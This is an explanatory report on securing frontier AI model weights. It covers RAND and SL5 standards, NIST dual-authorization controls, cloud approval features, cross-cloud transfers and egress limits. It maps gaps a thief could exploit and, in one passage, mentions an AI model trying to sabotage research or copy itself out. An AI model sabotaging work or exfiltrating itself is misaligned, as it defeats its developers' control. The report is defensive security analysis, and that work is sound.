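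It also means that losing a key can destroy a model, just as deleting the weights can. A developer could reduce this danger by keeping several encrypted copies under separate keys, or by dividing a key so that any three of seven holders can rebuild it. A divided key has spare shares but doesn't create a second way to get at the weights, so it seems compatible with RAND's policy. At SL5, staff may not break the security rules even when the system is down, so emergency access cannot bypass them.

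RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It recommended developing HSM-like devices for running models, similar to the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues later proposed.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn SL5 into requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and vetted staff.

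The attacker they have in mind is comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want to protect "covered models", which are those that pass a capability threshold set by the developer. One important case is a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be most valuable for their work inside the company.

The draft requires dual authorization for privileged commands, especially those that involve covered models or the keys that protect them. At least one custodian, a person with the highest of five internal clearances, must take part in every operation on weights. The developer must enforce the rule technically, either by splitting a key or by using an approval system. Thiergart and colleagues consider this particularly important because a private company cannot vet its employees as deeply as a government can.

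The most protected areas, called Red Zones, have two-person integrity, meaning two authorized people must be present at all times. People with the custodian clearance may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including employees one clearance lower, needs a custodian beside them throughout, and the developer logs what they do. People enter through a small room with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned inside.

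The clearances run from SenL-1, for ordinary office access, to SenL-5, for custodians. Employees at every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. From SenL-3 they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel and acknowledge the dual-authorization rules. The two highest levels involve interviews with the employee and referees. Custodians also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

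Custodians are screened again every 13 months and SenL-1 employees every 18. RAND recommends more frequent screening, every six months, for anyone with access to weights at SL3, but the Task Force adds continuous monitoring, which is most intensive for custodians. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether a company can reach SL5 without the government's help in checking its staff, and whether laws in states such as California and Illinois would allow the monitoring.

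A two-approver rule is a modest requirement against an attacker of this size, because any two custodians working together can satisfy it. The experts RAND consulted thought the most capable states would usually succeed in bribing somebody. The draft also includes a hardware cap on the data that can leave the machines holding the weights, which limits how much a corrupt pair could send over a network.

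It also bans interactive coding on those machines. Researchers can't type commands there directly, because all code must first pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature. The ban will frustrate researchers doing exploratory work, but they can still experiment freely on parts of the company's isolated network that don't hold the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as another kind of insider. They think the defences against states will also help against such a model, but version 0.1 has no measures written specifically for it.

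### The NIST controls

The Task Force built its draft on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that many organisations already use, also known as SP 800-53. Five of its controls ask for dual authorization:

- AC-3(2), for privileged commands and other actions;
- CM-5(4), for changes to a system;
- CP-9(7), for deleting or destroying backups;
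- AU-9(5), for moving or deleting audit records;
- MP-6(7), for wiping storage media.

Together, the NIST controls protect against more than RAND's measures do. Those measures address only the theft of weights, not attacks that damage a model or make it unavailable. A developer that followed RAND's list exactly might require several people to approve copying a model but only one to approve erasing every backup. CP-9(7) and MP-6(7) fill that gap. CM-5(4) can protect the approval system's settings, and AU-9(5) can protect the records that would reveal misuse.

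NIST leaves the scope of these controls to whoever adopts them. AC-3(2), which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization for commands or actions that the organisation itself lists. A developer could list one rarely used command, leave out copying weights, and still say that it enforces dual authorization. Customers and auditors should therefore ask to see the list. For weights, it should at least include exporting or publishing a model, using the master key, and changing the list of approvers.

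The controls also differ in what they require of the two people. AC-3(2) requires approval by two authorized individuals. *Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, myctrl.tools' copy of NIST's text on deleting backups, requires two people with enough skill to judge whether the proposed deletion follows the organisation's policy, which is a better model for weights.

NIST advises organisations to consider rotating approval duties for both commands and backups to reduce the risk of collusion. Two colleagues who approve each other's requests for years come to trust each other, and a dishonest one learns who never asks questions. With rotation, someone who bribes an approver may find that a different person is on duty when the request is filed.

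Rotation is harder when the pool is small. With at most 20 people able to copy weights, and only a few custodians, the same people will soon be paired again. A developer might train more approvers, but it should remove each person's permission when their turn ends so that the pool does not grow with every rotation.

NIST cautions organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when protecting public safety or the environment calls for an immediate response. For an AI developer, the clearest example is stopping a model that is doing harm. One person should be able to do that, since the company can restart the model later. Deleting the model's weights can wait for a second person.

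A related NIST publication, SP 800-172, covers government contractors that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Its rule 3.1.1e, as quoted in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, is to "employ dual authorization to execute critical or sensitive system and organizational operations" affecting such information. That number comes from the 2021 edition, which NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) replaced in May.

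The requirements in SP 800-172 apply to a company only through a contract or similar agreement with a federal agency. NIST does not expect agencies to select all of them, and each agency chooses based on its needs and assessment of risk. A developer's own commercial model would not normally be government information. AI companies are therefore seldom obliged to follow SP 800-172, though it is a source of good wording for their own policies.

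### What developers promise and where they stand

Companies' public commitments are usually less specific than these rules. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide that applies existing risk standards to AI, cites Anthropic's practices as an example of multi-party authorization for the systems that develop and run frontier models. It also reports that several developers have committed to investing in cybersecurity and insider-threat controls to protect unreleased weights. A company could keep that commitment by hiring investigators or buying monitoring software, without requiring a second person to approve anything.

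The *Profile* recommends that developers adopt NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or a rough equivalent, such as SP 800-172 or the high-impact set of controls from SP 800-53. One advantage is that auditors already know these standards. But a developer that reports following NIST has not shown whether one engineer can copy its best model. To show this, it would have to publish which actions need approval, how many people must agree, and whether anyone is exempt.

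Companies' own scales are also easy to confuse with RAND's. Anthropic's ASL-3 has a similar name to SL3 and a two-party rule resembling what RAND asks for at that level, but a company can meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3. ASL-3 leaves out insiders who have or can request access to the weights, and SL3's limits and approvals are mainly aimed at those insiders.

Outside estimates of the level that developers have reached are rough. In a later study on protecting the research insights behind models, RAND observes that the measures at the lower levels are close to the industry's best practices, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart noted that companies do not state their level publicly, and personally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and reaching SL3,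 and that a few had perhaps started on SL4.

Thiergart also said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. RAND rules out this practice at SL2. Each level includes the ones below it, so a developer whose researchers still do this has not reached SL3, even if it requires two people to approve every copy from its main storage.

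## Approval features in commercial clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer cloud customers optional features that block an action until another person approves it. These features mostly protect backups, encryption keys and administrators' settings. They generally don't cover copying a large file out of ordinary storage, which is how a thief would take a model, so a developer that wants approval for each copy has to build part of the system itself.

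### One request in AWS

AWS launched Multi-party approval on 17 June 2025 as a free addition to its backup service (AWS, 2025). An administrator first creates a team of three to 20 approvers and sets how many of them must approve a request, with a minimum of two. Each approver gets an email invitation that expires after 24 hours, and the team becomes active only if all of them accept.

From then on, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, the administrator cannot change the team's members or threshold, or delete the team, without the existing team's approval.

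The size limits still allow weak teams. A customer could require only two approvals from a team of 20, which is much easier to compromise than three from a team of five.

A request then runs as follows:

1. The requester tries to carry out a protected operation. AWS checks their ordinary permissions and turns away anyone who lacks them.
2. AWS puts the operation on hold, opens an approval session that lasts 24 hours, and emails the approvers a link.
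3. Each approver signs in to a separate website, the approval portal. It shows who made the request, the operation, the time, the account and region it came from, and any comment from the requester. The approver accepts or rejects.
4. When enough approvers have accepted, AWS runs the operation at once, without waiting for the rest of the team.
5. If the 24 hours run out first, AWS rejects the request. Silence counts as a refusal.

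AWS runs the held operation itself, so the requester never receives a token that a thief could steal or use for something else. AWS uses the requester's permissions, which the requester must still have when the request is approved, according to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*. Security staff who suspect an engineer can therefore stop a pending request by removing the engineer's access.

AWS does not email approvers the outcome of a request, so an approver who rejected one has to check the portal to learn whether enough colleagues accepted it. A developer could send entries from CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, to its security staff so that they see each approval as it happens.

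Approvers also leave the company or stop reading their email. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to send an approval team a test request to see who still responds, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026). A harder problem to fix is that AWS stores every approval team in its Northern Virginia region, so an outage there could delay approvals for vaults elsewhere.

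### Why the team can sit in a separate organization

AWS built the feature for companies that have lost control of their own accounts. If an attacker gets the root login, which has every permission, and locks the staff out, the company's backups may be intact in a logically air-gapped vault, AWS's isolated store for backups, but the company cannot reach them. Before June 2025, it had to work through AWS's support staff. Now it can open a new account and request access to the vault from there, subject to agreement from its approval team.

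Multi-party approval works only if the attacker does not also control the approvers' accounts. In AWS, an organization is a group of accounts under one management account, and whoever controls the management account can interfere with the rest. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* therefore recommends a second organization for recovery, with its own login system. The approval team belongs to that organization, and an administrator shares it with the accounts that own the vaults. Someone who takes over the main organization then cannot log in as an approver or delete the team.

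This would be a sensible way for an AI developer to protect the last good backup of a model. Once the team agrees, AWS creates a read-only access point to the vault, and the requester can restore any of the backups into the new account. Restoring a model means copying it, so the approvers have in effect agreed to a copy of everything in the vault. A developer could limit this by giving each important model its own vault.

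The approval applies only to an additional way of accessing the vault, so staff in the account that owns the vault can still restore from it with their normal permissions. The feature helps a developer that might lose its weights to an attacker, but does little to stop an engineer from stealing them.

### Which operations AWS covers

In late May 2026, AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* listed seven protected operations. Four concern backup vaults: opening the access point, revoking it, and attaching or detaching an approval team. The other three belong to Payment Cryptography, a service for the keys that banks and card companies use. They are attaching a team, detaching a team, and importing a root certificate, which determines whose keys the service will trust. AWS (2026) added that protection on 30 April.

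The list included no operations from S3, the ordinary AWS file storage, or the AWS Key Management Service. Customers cannot add operations, because AWS sets the list. So an engineer who has permission to read a folder of weights in S3, and to use the key that encrypts them, can copy a model without anyone else's approval.

Deletion is no better covered. AWS's *How do I turn on MFA delete for my Amazon S3 bucket?* describes a setting that lets only the root user permanently delete stored versions of a file, after using a second login device. One person with the root login and the device can do this alone. Deleting an encryption key also makes the weights it encrypts unreadable. According to AWS's *Control access to key deletion* (2026), anyone with full administrator access can schedule a key's deletion in the key service alone, although a waiting period gives colleagues time to cancel.

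### An emailed code compared with a security key

Approvers sign in to the portal through IAM Identity Center, the AWS login service for a company's staff. An administrator of that service could reset an approver's credentials, or change how the approver logs in, and then vote as that approver. One administrator might be able to do this for every approver on the team.

In February 2026, AWS began emailing approvers a six-digit code for each vote, which they must enter within ten minutes and three attempts (AWS, 2026). On 27 May, it extended the requirement to votes on backup vaults, for both existing and new teams (AWS, 2026). An administrator who resets an approver's password to vote as them now also needs access to the approver's email.

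An approver can type an emailed code into a fake website, and the attacker then has up to ten minutes to use it. A physical security key is much stronger against this attack, because the real portal rejects a signature made for a fake site. The emailed code is also weak against an intruder on the approver's laptop, where the mailbox is probably open. A key that the approver had to touch for every vote would require someone to be physically present.

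But a security key alone does not stop the attack that worried AWS, because the identity administrator could register a new key under the approver's name. The emailed code makes that harder if someone else runs the company's email. A developer should require a security key for signing in and an emailed code for voting, and should keep the login and mail systems under different administrators.

### Microsoft's backup guard and role approvals

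Microsoft Azure's multi-user authorization feature protects backups from destructive changes, such as deleting them or shortening how long Azure keeps them. The customer creates an object called a Resource Guard and gives it to a security administrator. To make a destructive change, a backup administrator needs a role on the guard as well as on the vault that holds the backups. The security administrator grants the guard role temporarily, and Azure checks for it before running the operation.

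Microsoft's *Create a Resource Guard and enable Multi-user authorization in Azure Backup* explains that the security administrator can exempt most operations from multi-user authorization, but not removing the guard's protection from a vault or switching off soft delete, which keeps deleted backups recoverable for a while.

The approval lets the backup administrator carry out any of the guarded operations for as long as they hold the role. The security administrator has to make sure the role ends, and Microsoft suggests a tool that revokes it automatically. Microsoft also advises granting only the narrow "Backup MUA Operator" role, since broader ones would let the backup administrator delete the guard.

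Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* compares three places to put the guard. Putting it in the same subscription as the vault gives the least separation between the two administrators. A different subscription is better, and a different tenant (a separate company directory with its own users) is best, though harder to test. The reasoning is much the same as for using a second organization in AWS.

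The guard does not cover anything done directly to the original data, so an engineer with ordinary access could copy or delete a model even while its backup was protected. Microsoft says the guard also protects restores and changes to encryption settings, but its main list of critical operations omits restores. A developer that relies on the guard should test whether Azure blocks a restore without approval.

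Microsoft's separate backup service for email and documents added a similar control over hard-to-reverse actions in October 2026, according to *Critical action approval in Microsoft 365 Backup* (Asböck, 2026).

Microsoft's role approvals come closer to what protecting weights requires. With Privileged Identity Management, an eligible employee activates a powerful role for between one and 24 hours instead of holding it permanently, and the customer can require someone to approve the activation first. Some Azure roles allow people to read stored files, so a developer could give nobody standing permission to read the weights and require approval each time. However, the approval would cover a whole session, during which the engineer could copy any model the role can read.

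A request never needs more than one approval. Microsoft explains that the first approver to respond decides the request, that nobody can approve their own request, and that programs cannot approve requests. Naming ten approvers makes a quick answer more likely, but an attacker then needs to deceive only one of the ten. Customers cannot add a second stage, such as requiring the security team's consent after a manager's. Approvers type a justification for their decision, but the one in Microsoft's sample is "Trusted User", which would be of little help to an investigator.

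Employees may have to enter a support ticket number to activate a role, but Microsoft says the system doesn't check the number against any ticketing system. An employee who has activated a role on a company laptop can use the role from another device unless the customer writes a second rule to prevent this.

A single administrator can also change the approval requirement. A Privileged Role Administrator can change it for roles in the company directory. An Owner or User Access Administrator can change it for roles over Azure resources such as storage, according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*. Anyone who holds one of these roles permanently can therefore bypass the approval.

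### Google's approvals

Google Cloud has a comparable feature called Privileged Access Manager, which gives an employee a role for a limited time and can require an approver to agree first.

Google Workspace, the company's email and office software, has a separate approval system for administrators. Weights do not belong in Workspace, but many companies' staff use their Workspace accounts to log in to other systems. An administrator who turned off two-step login could weaken every approver's account. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* covers that change, along with account recovery, outside login providers and other settings. The approver sees the current and proposed settings side by side, and the change takes effect once they approve it. A request expires after three days, which is long enough to span a weekend.

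In December 2025, Google extended approvals to exports from Vault, an archive in which administrators can search a whole company's data (Google, 2025). The setting is off by default and applies only to exports started in the Vault interface. Exports through the API, which programs use, need no approval, because Google did not want to break customers' automation. An administrator who can write a short script may therefore be able to export data without a second person's approval.

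A super administrator can turn off Google's entire approval system, and Google's list of protected changes does not include this one. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, closed this gap in its own product. Its *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026), released in August, lists changing the approval settings and granting administrative roles among the operations that need a second person.

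### Approval before a key leaves

Key managers come closer to protecting a copy of the weights, because a thief who has only the encrypted weights still needs the key. Fortanix can require a quorum before anyone exports a key, whether it is encrypted whole under another key or split into components. The customer can require approvers to use a security key or re-enter their password. Only keys that the customer has marked as exportable can be exported, so it is simpler never to mark the master key that protects the weights.

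Somebody might decrypt the weights without exporting the key, so the quorum also needs to cover using the key. Fortanix offers this, but the setting applies to every cryptographic operation on every key in the same group. If the group includes the key that machines use to load the model, each restart would wait for approvers. A developer could put the rarely used keys for backups and for copies sent outside in a separate group and turn the setting on only there.

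Other vendors use approvals to guard against the loss of an encryption key. A sample policy from Thales requires two approvals to delete a key. ServiceNow's *Quorum Control Policy* covers customers of its workplace software who hold their own encryption key. In its example, four of five approvers must agree before the customer can withdraw the key, because withdrawal shuts down the customer's service until the key is restored.

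The products differ most in the last two columns:

| Product | Protected act | Who approves | Threshold | If nobody answers | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Multi-party approval | Opening a backup vault to another account; importing a payment root certificate | A team of 3 to 20 | 2 or more | Refused after 24 hours | The team itself must agree |
| Microsoft backup guard | Deleting backups or weakening their protection | The security administrator | 1 | The operation fails | The backup administrator, with the security administrator's consent |
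| Microsoft role approval | Activating a powerful role | Any named approver | 1 | Lapses after 24 hours | One administrator with the right role |
| Google Workspace | Changing security settings; exporting from Vault | Another administrator | 1 | Lapses after 3 days | One super administrator |
| Fortanix key manager | Exporting, deleting or using a key | Chosen people or programs | Set by the customer | Stays blocked | The existing quorum must agree |

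### Putting an approval in front of an ordinary copy

If a cloud's approval feature doesn't cover an action, a developer can deny that action to everyone except a service that requires approvals. Cloud permission systems let customers write rules that deny an action regardless of who requests it, and in AWS these rules override any permission granted elsewhere. For example, AWS describes a rule for its key management service that stops people from disabling or deleting a recently used key.

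For weights, the arrangement could have four parts:

1. A rule on the storage refuses to let anyone read the weights, except the machines that run the model and one program, the copying service.
2. A rule on the encryption key refuses decryption to everyone else in the same way, so that a mistake in the storage rule does not expose readable weights.
3. Engineers send their requests to the copying service. It collects the approvals, checks that they match the exact files and destination, and makes the copy.
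4. Nobody can change these rules, or the copying service's code, without a second person's approval.

AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* describes a looser pattern, in which an employee asks for access, someone checks that they need it, and the access later expires. This is easier to build and suits research that nobody can describe in advance. For a finished model, the copying service is safer because no engineer gets read access to the files.

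The exception for the machines that run the model is the weak point, so the developer also has to block logins to them, review changes to their software and limit what they can send out. The copying service needs people to maintain it, and when it breaks, nobody can make a copy by the normal route.

The developer can easily test the arrangement by storing a harmless file under the same rules and asking its most privileged engineer to copy it without approval. If the copy succeeds, some permission is broader than the developer thought.

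### The top administrator and the provider

All these rules depend on who controls the account they sit in. In AWS, the root user of the account that holds the weights can rewrite the rules on its storage. The management account has power over that root user because, according to AWS's *Updating the root user email*, it can change the email address attached to the root login of any account in its own organization. Putting the approval team in a separate organization would protect the team from this, but not the storage rules in the main organization.

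AWS's organization-wide restrictions also do not apply to the management account, so weights should never be stored there. Two people should split its credentials, for example with one holding the password and the other the security key, and every login should alert the security staff.

The provider enforces approvals with its own software and can help a customer bypass them. A team that has lost too many approvers cannot approve the changes needed to restore it. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting*, a customer whose approvers can no longer log in should set up a new login system, name new approvers, and open a support ticket. If AWS accepts the case, it explains how to recover the team. A support employee's judgement then replaces the quorum's approval, and an attacker with a convincing story could try to exploit that. RAND rules out recovery at SL5 for this reason. Test requests and spare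 approvers make it less likely that a developer will need to open a ticket.

Google's Access Approval and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox let a customer approve or refuse requests from support staff to look at its data. They apply only to staff who follow the provider's procedure, so an employee who can reach the machines another way does not need the customer's approval.

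## Copying weights and moving them between clouds

Suppose a developer has trained a 2-terabyte model on cloud A and wants to run it on cloud B, which belongs to a different company. Sending the files at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. Arranging the transfer takes much longer because several people have to agree on what may leave A, where it may go, and which machines may open it.

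### One transfer from start to finish

The transfer below has eight steps, and people give their approval at four of them.

| Step | What happens | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Engineers build the software that will run the model at B and record its hash | Two reviewers approve that exact version |
| 2. Request | An engineer names the model's hash, the copy to read from, the address at B, the reason, and the number of new copies, here one | Several people at the A end, including a senior security executive |
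| 3. Destination | The person who runs the developer's account at B checks the address and who can read it | That person, who must not have taken part in step 2 |
| 4. Sending | A copying service encrypts the files under a new key and sends them | Nobody, because the service acts on the approvals in steps 2 and 3 |
| 5. Key release | A machine at B proves what software it is running and receives the key | Nobody, because a key service compares the proof with the version from step 1 |
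| 6. Check | The machine decrypts the files and compares their hash with the one in the request | Nobody |
| 7. Clean-up | The service removes temporary copies and updates the register of copies | Nobody |
| 8. Removal | If this is a move, the developer deletes the copy at A | Two people, some days later |

A thief would most want to change the destination address in a transfer request. An engineer could ask to send the model to a storage folder whose name differs by one letter from the real one, and the approvers at cloud A might not notice because they have never worked with the account at cloud B. The person who runs that account would notice, and should check the address against their own records rather than a link in the request, which the engineer wrote.

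The copying service hashes the files as it reads them and stops if the hash does not match the one in the request, so nobody can swap in another model after the approvals.

Once the encrypted files have left A, security depends on protecting their key, which is 32 bytes long and fits in a text message.

No person supervises the key service when it releases the file key, so the exchange has to be hard to fake. The machine at B generates a public and private key pair inside its protected area. Its processor then signs a statement containing a hash of the running software, the public key, and a random number that the key service has just sent. The key service checks that a genuine chip signed the statement, that the software is the approved version, and that the random number is the one it sent, which stops anyone from replaying an old statement. It then encrypts the file key with the machine's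 public key, so only that machine can decrypt it.

A thief might still misuse the approved software. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could combine several permitted operations to extract the weights, and write that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. The reviewers in step 1 therefore have to consider what the software could do if given unusual instructions, which is harder than looking for a copy command. The key service should also count the machines that receive keys and refuse any beyond the approved number.

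The hash check in step 6 catches damaged or substituted files but not mistakes in the software that runs them, so the developer should also ask the model a fixed set of questions at the source and the destination and compare the answers.

A transfer can leave easily forgotten data on the copying service's disk, in fragments of failed uploads, in automatic backups, and in old versions that the storage system keeps by default. The copying service should encrypt the weights in memory and never write them unencrypted to disk. After the machines at B re-encrypt the weights under a permanent key, the developer can destroy the transfer key, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

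Deleting the original needs an approval of its own, which the approvers should give only after the copy at B has passed its checks.

### Who runs the check

No cloud company's approval feature can cover this transfer, because each company controls only its own accounts and logins. Cloud A can detect that somebody is reading a large file and sending it elsewhere, but it cannot determine whether the folder at B belongs to the developer or a thief. Cloud B can detect a large file arriving, which is normal for a storage service. Neither company can check who approved what at the other.

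The developer has to run the copying service and the key service itself. The copying service is an attractive target because it can reach both the weights and the destination storage, so it should have no permanent login to either cloud. The source cloud account issues permission to read one model when its approvers consent. The destination cloud account issues permission to write to one folder when the person responsible for it consents. Both permissions expire within a couple of hours, so someone who breaks into the copying service on a day without transfers finds none to use.

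The key service should run outside both clouds, for example in hardware security modules on the developer's own premises. If cloud B ran it, B's administrators would control both the encrypted files and the key. With the service on the developer's premises, machines at B cannot load the model after a restart if the service is down. A second key service in another building reduces this risk, but the developer must then guard both.

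### A register of copies

A register of copies is a list of every place where a model's weights are stored or loaded. The entry for a new copy would give the model's hash, the copy's location and country, the key that encrypts it, the approval that allowed it, the person responsible, and a date by which somebody must renew or delete it. Without that date, copies made for a three-week test tend to stay for years.

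The copying service's register lists only approved copies, so the developer has to compare it with other records to find unapproved ones. The key service's log is the most useful, because any machine that received a key has had readable weights in memory. If the register shows 400 machines at one cloud and the log shows 401, somebody has to find the extra machine. The developer can also ask each cloud for a list of very large files, but a thief can split a model into small pieces, and a rounded or re-encrypted copy will not match the original's hash.

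RAND also suggests that the developer set a trap by putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee is meant to use, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it. RAND adds that many experts think such traps don't work. They can work only if most staff don't know which copies are fake, which is one reason to restrict who can read the register. Another reason is that the register would show a thief where every copy is.

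### Limits on how fast data can leave

A thief who gets past the copying service still has to move the files out. If an egress limit lets the machines holding the weights send data out only very slowly, nobody can move out a whole model without first raising the limit, and the developer can require several people to approve that. For the transfer to B, the approvers would in effect raise the limit for one address, for two hours and for slightly more than two terabytes. The limit should drop again once that much data has passed, so that a dishonest engineer can't send a second model on the same approval.

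Anthropic described its egress limits in May 2025 as more unusual and experimental than the other controls it introduced with them. It expects the limits eventually to be low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its systems would very probably be detected before taking a whole model. It also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems. It has not published the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

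Under SL3 in RAND's study, the limited-output server on which researchers run their own code should send out less than about 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a 2-terabyte model. That rate is about 890 bits a second. RAND puts human reading speed at about 100 bits a second, so the server could send text as fast as nearly nine people could read it.

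RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month and setting a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. These figures are inconsistent with the 1 per cent limit, because 50 accounts could together take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 per cent of a 2-terabyte model. RAND reasons that even several researchers pooling their quotas would need a long time to remove a model. A single researcher would, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could remove the whole model in 40 months.

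Quantising the model from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink it to 500 gigabytes. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will do this, since 4-bit models still perform well. The following table shows how long it would take to remove such a copy under different limits.

| Limit | Most that can leave in a year | Time to remove the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour from one server | 3.5 GB | 143 years |
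| 1% of the full weights a year | 20 GB | 25 years |
| 5% a year, RAND's example for SL4 | 100 GB | 5 years |
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 accounts | 600 GB | 10 months |
| 50 GB a month, RAND's limit for an isolated SL5 network | 600 GB | 10 months |

The SL5 limit is stricter than its figure suggests, because at that level several people must also review and approve anything that leaves the network. No comparable review covers the 50 quotas, so a developer that uses them should also cap their total. Sharing 20 gigabytes a year among 50 accounts gives each about 33 megabytes a month. That is plenty for text and tables but far too little for a researcher who wants to save detailed recordings of the model's internal activity.

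### Do the limits work?

The argument for egress limits is that they are simple. A developer can measure how much data passes through a cable, even though it can't rule out unknown flaws in its software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat the hardware cap as the last defence, which holds even if an attack goes undetected.

The main doubt about this approach is how small a dangerous set of weights could be. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for any given word, and RAND thinks that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they look. For a 2-terabyte model, a limit of 1 per cent of the reduced size per year is 2 gigabytes, or about 230 kilobytes an hour, so RAND's own example of 400 kilobytes would be too high. RAND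 concedes that the approach may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

Outbound traffic is also hard to limit when a model serves the public, because its answers have to leave the data centre. Suppose a data centre produces a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, or 4 megabytes a second of legitimate traffic. If the cap is 10 per cent higher than that, an intruder using only the spare capacity can send out a 500-gigabyte copy of the weights in about two weeks. RAND's 5 per cent limit for SL4, which covers every connection, would allow only about 800 tokens a second, enough for roughly 25 people to receive answers at a comfortable speed.

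Thiergart and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they consider models used mainly inside the company, where developers can reduce traffic by sending only final results and leaving out the model's intermediate reasoning. They state that the cap depends on the weights being much larger than the necessary output, and that developers need other controls when this isn't true. For a public service, the other control would be software that lets out only text the model has generated, backed by monitoring for weights hidden in that text.

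Each additional copy weakens the limits on how much data the other sites may send out. If a model runs at 20 sites and each may send out 5 per cent of the model's size a year, an attacker inside all of them can take a different twentieth from each and have the whole model within a year. The developer should divide one limit among all the sites in the register, and lower each site's share when it approves a new site.

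Someone must be able to change the limit, and anyone who can change it alone can bypass the approvals. RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware at SL4, for instance with cables that have limited bandwidth. It also recommends storing test software alongside the weights. This software constantly tries to copy itself to the internet, so that the developer finds any gap before a thief does.

### Sending a drive

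If nobody can raise the limit on outgoing data, an approved copy that exceeds it has to travel some other way. The SL5 Task Force's draft keeps the weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated networks each within one building, and forbids direct cables between them. Transfers over the limit have to go on encrypted physical media, in practice a drive that somebody carries.

A drive has the advantage that two people can keep it in sight and will notice if it goes missing. The key should stay behind until the drive has arrived and attestation has confirmed what software the machines there run. The quorum then matters most when staff connect the drive to the machines holding the weights, because the limit no longer protects the weights at that point.

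RAND's SL5 rules for drives are stricter than the Task Force's. Any device used to carry data out of an isolated network must hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 20 gigabytes for this model. The full weights may leave only inside an HSM-like device, which nobody has yet built for frontier models. The Task Force's rule lets companies move a model with equipment they can already buy.

The rule is hardest on developers that train one model at several sites. In ordinary training, the machines continually combine what they have learned, and the data they exchange can be as large as the model. One 2-terabyte drive a day carries as much data as a steady 185-megabit-per-second connection, but each site has to wait a day for the others' results. Thiergart and colleagues write that such training may prove infeasible under their rule, or may need very different methods. As a speculative example,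 they suggest reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, with the sites combining their results once a day by drive.

They present the rule as an open question. Their draft already requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on ordinary links between sites, but they don't know whether even this would protect a long-distance connection against the most capable states. If security researchers showed that it would, the main reason for the drives would disappear.

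### The cloud company's own people

The approvals in the worked transfer bind the developer's staff, but not cloud B's employees, who control the building, the machines and the network.

In November 2025, when Microsoft joined Amazon and Google in offering Claude, a critic argued publicly that this put Anthropic in breach of its own security policy. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies hosting the model. Claude was available in many of those companies' ordinary regions, so its weights had to be there. The critic argued that a team with a senior executive's backing could alter the access logs or have a new server set up on a machine it controlled, and with unlimited physical access could read the weights from memory. The critic thought it about as likely as not that at least one of the three companies had a team capable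 of this, and estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of them would consider it worth the risk within a year.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that its ASL-3 protections covered every place it deployed models, including the clouds, but would not discuss particular partners. Later the officer pointed to the May 2025 amendment, which put sophisticated insiders out of scope. A colleague argued that this exclusion covered people at partner companies who had authorized access to the weights, and that Anthropic's own staff with such access outnumbered them. The colleague also doubted that a partner's executives would approve a theft. The colleague thought that the main danger from models of that generation came from individuals and small terrorist groups, and that ordinary strong security would stop them.

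Much of the argument was about the word "insider". The policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". Read literally, that includes anyone who can reach the servers, a group the critic estimated at 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. If the term covers only people authorized to access the weights, the exclusion is small, but Anthropic has then promised to stop attacks by a data-centre manager who lacks that access. The colleague could not explain the wording and offered to press for a clearer version.

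Another participant defended the clouds, pointing out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee has a login that can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that people with physical possession of a machine have a long record of defeating such designs. The published evidence favours the critic on this point. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that chip makers still excluded such attacks from the protections they promised.

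Anthropic has a stronger case that a cloud partner would not try to steal a model, because a company caught doing so would face criminal charges and lose the trust its business depends on. But a developer's security policy should make clear whether it relies on technical controls or on the partner's self-interest, and Anthropic's wording did not.

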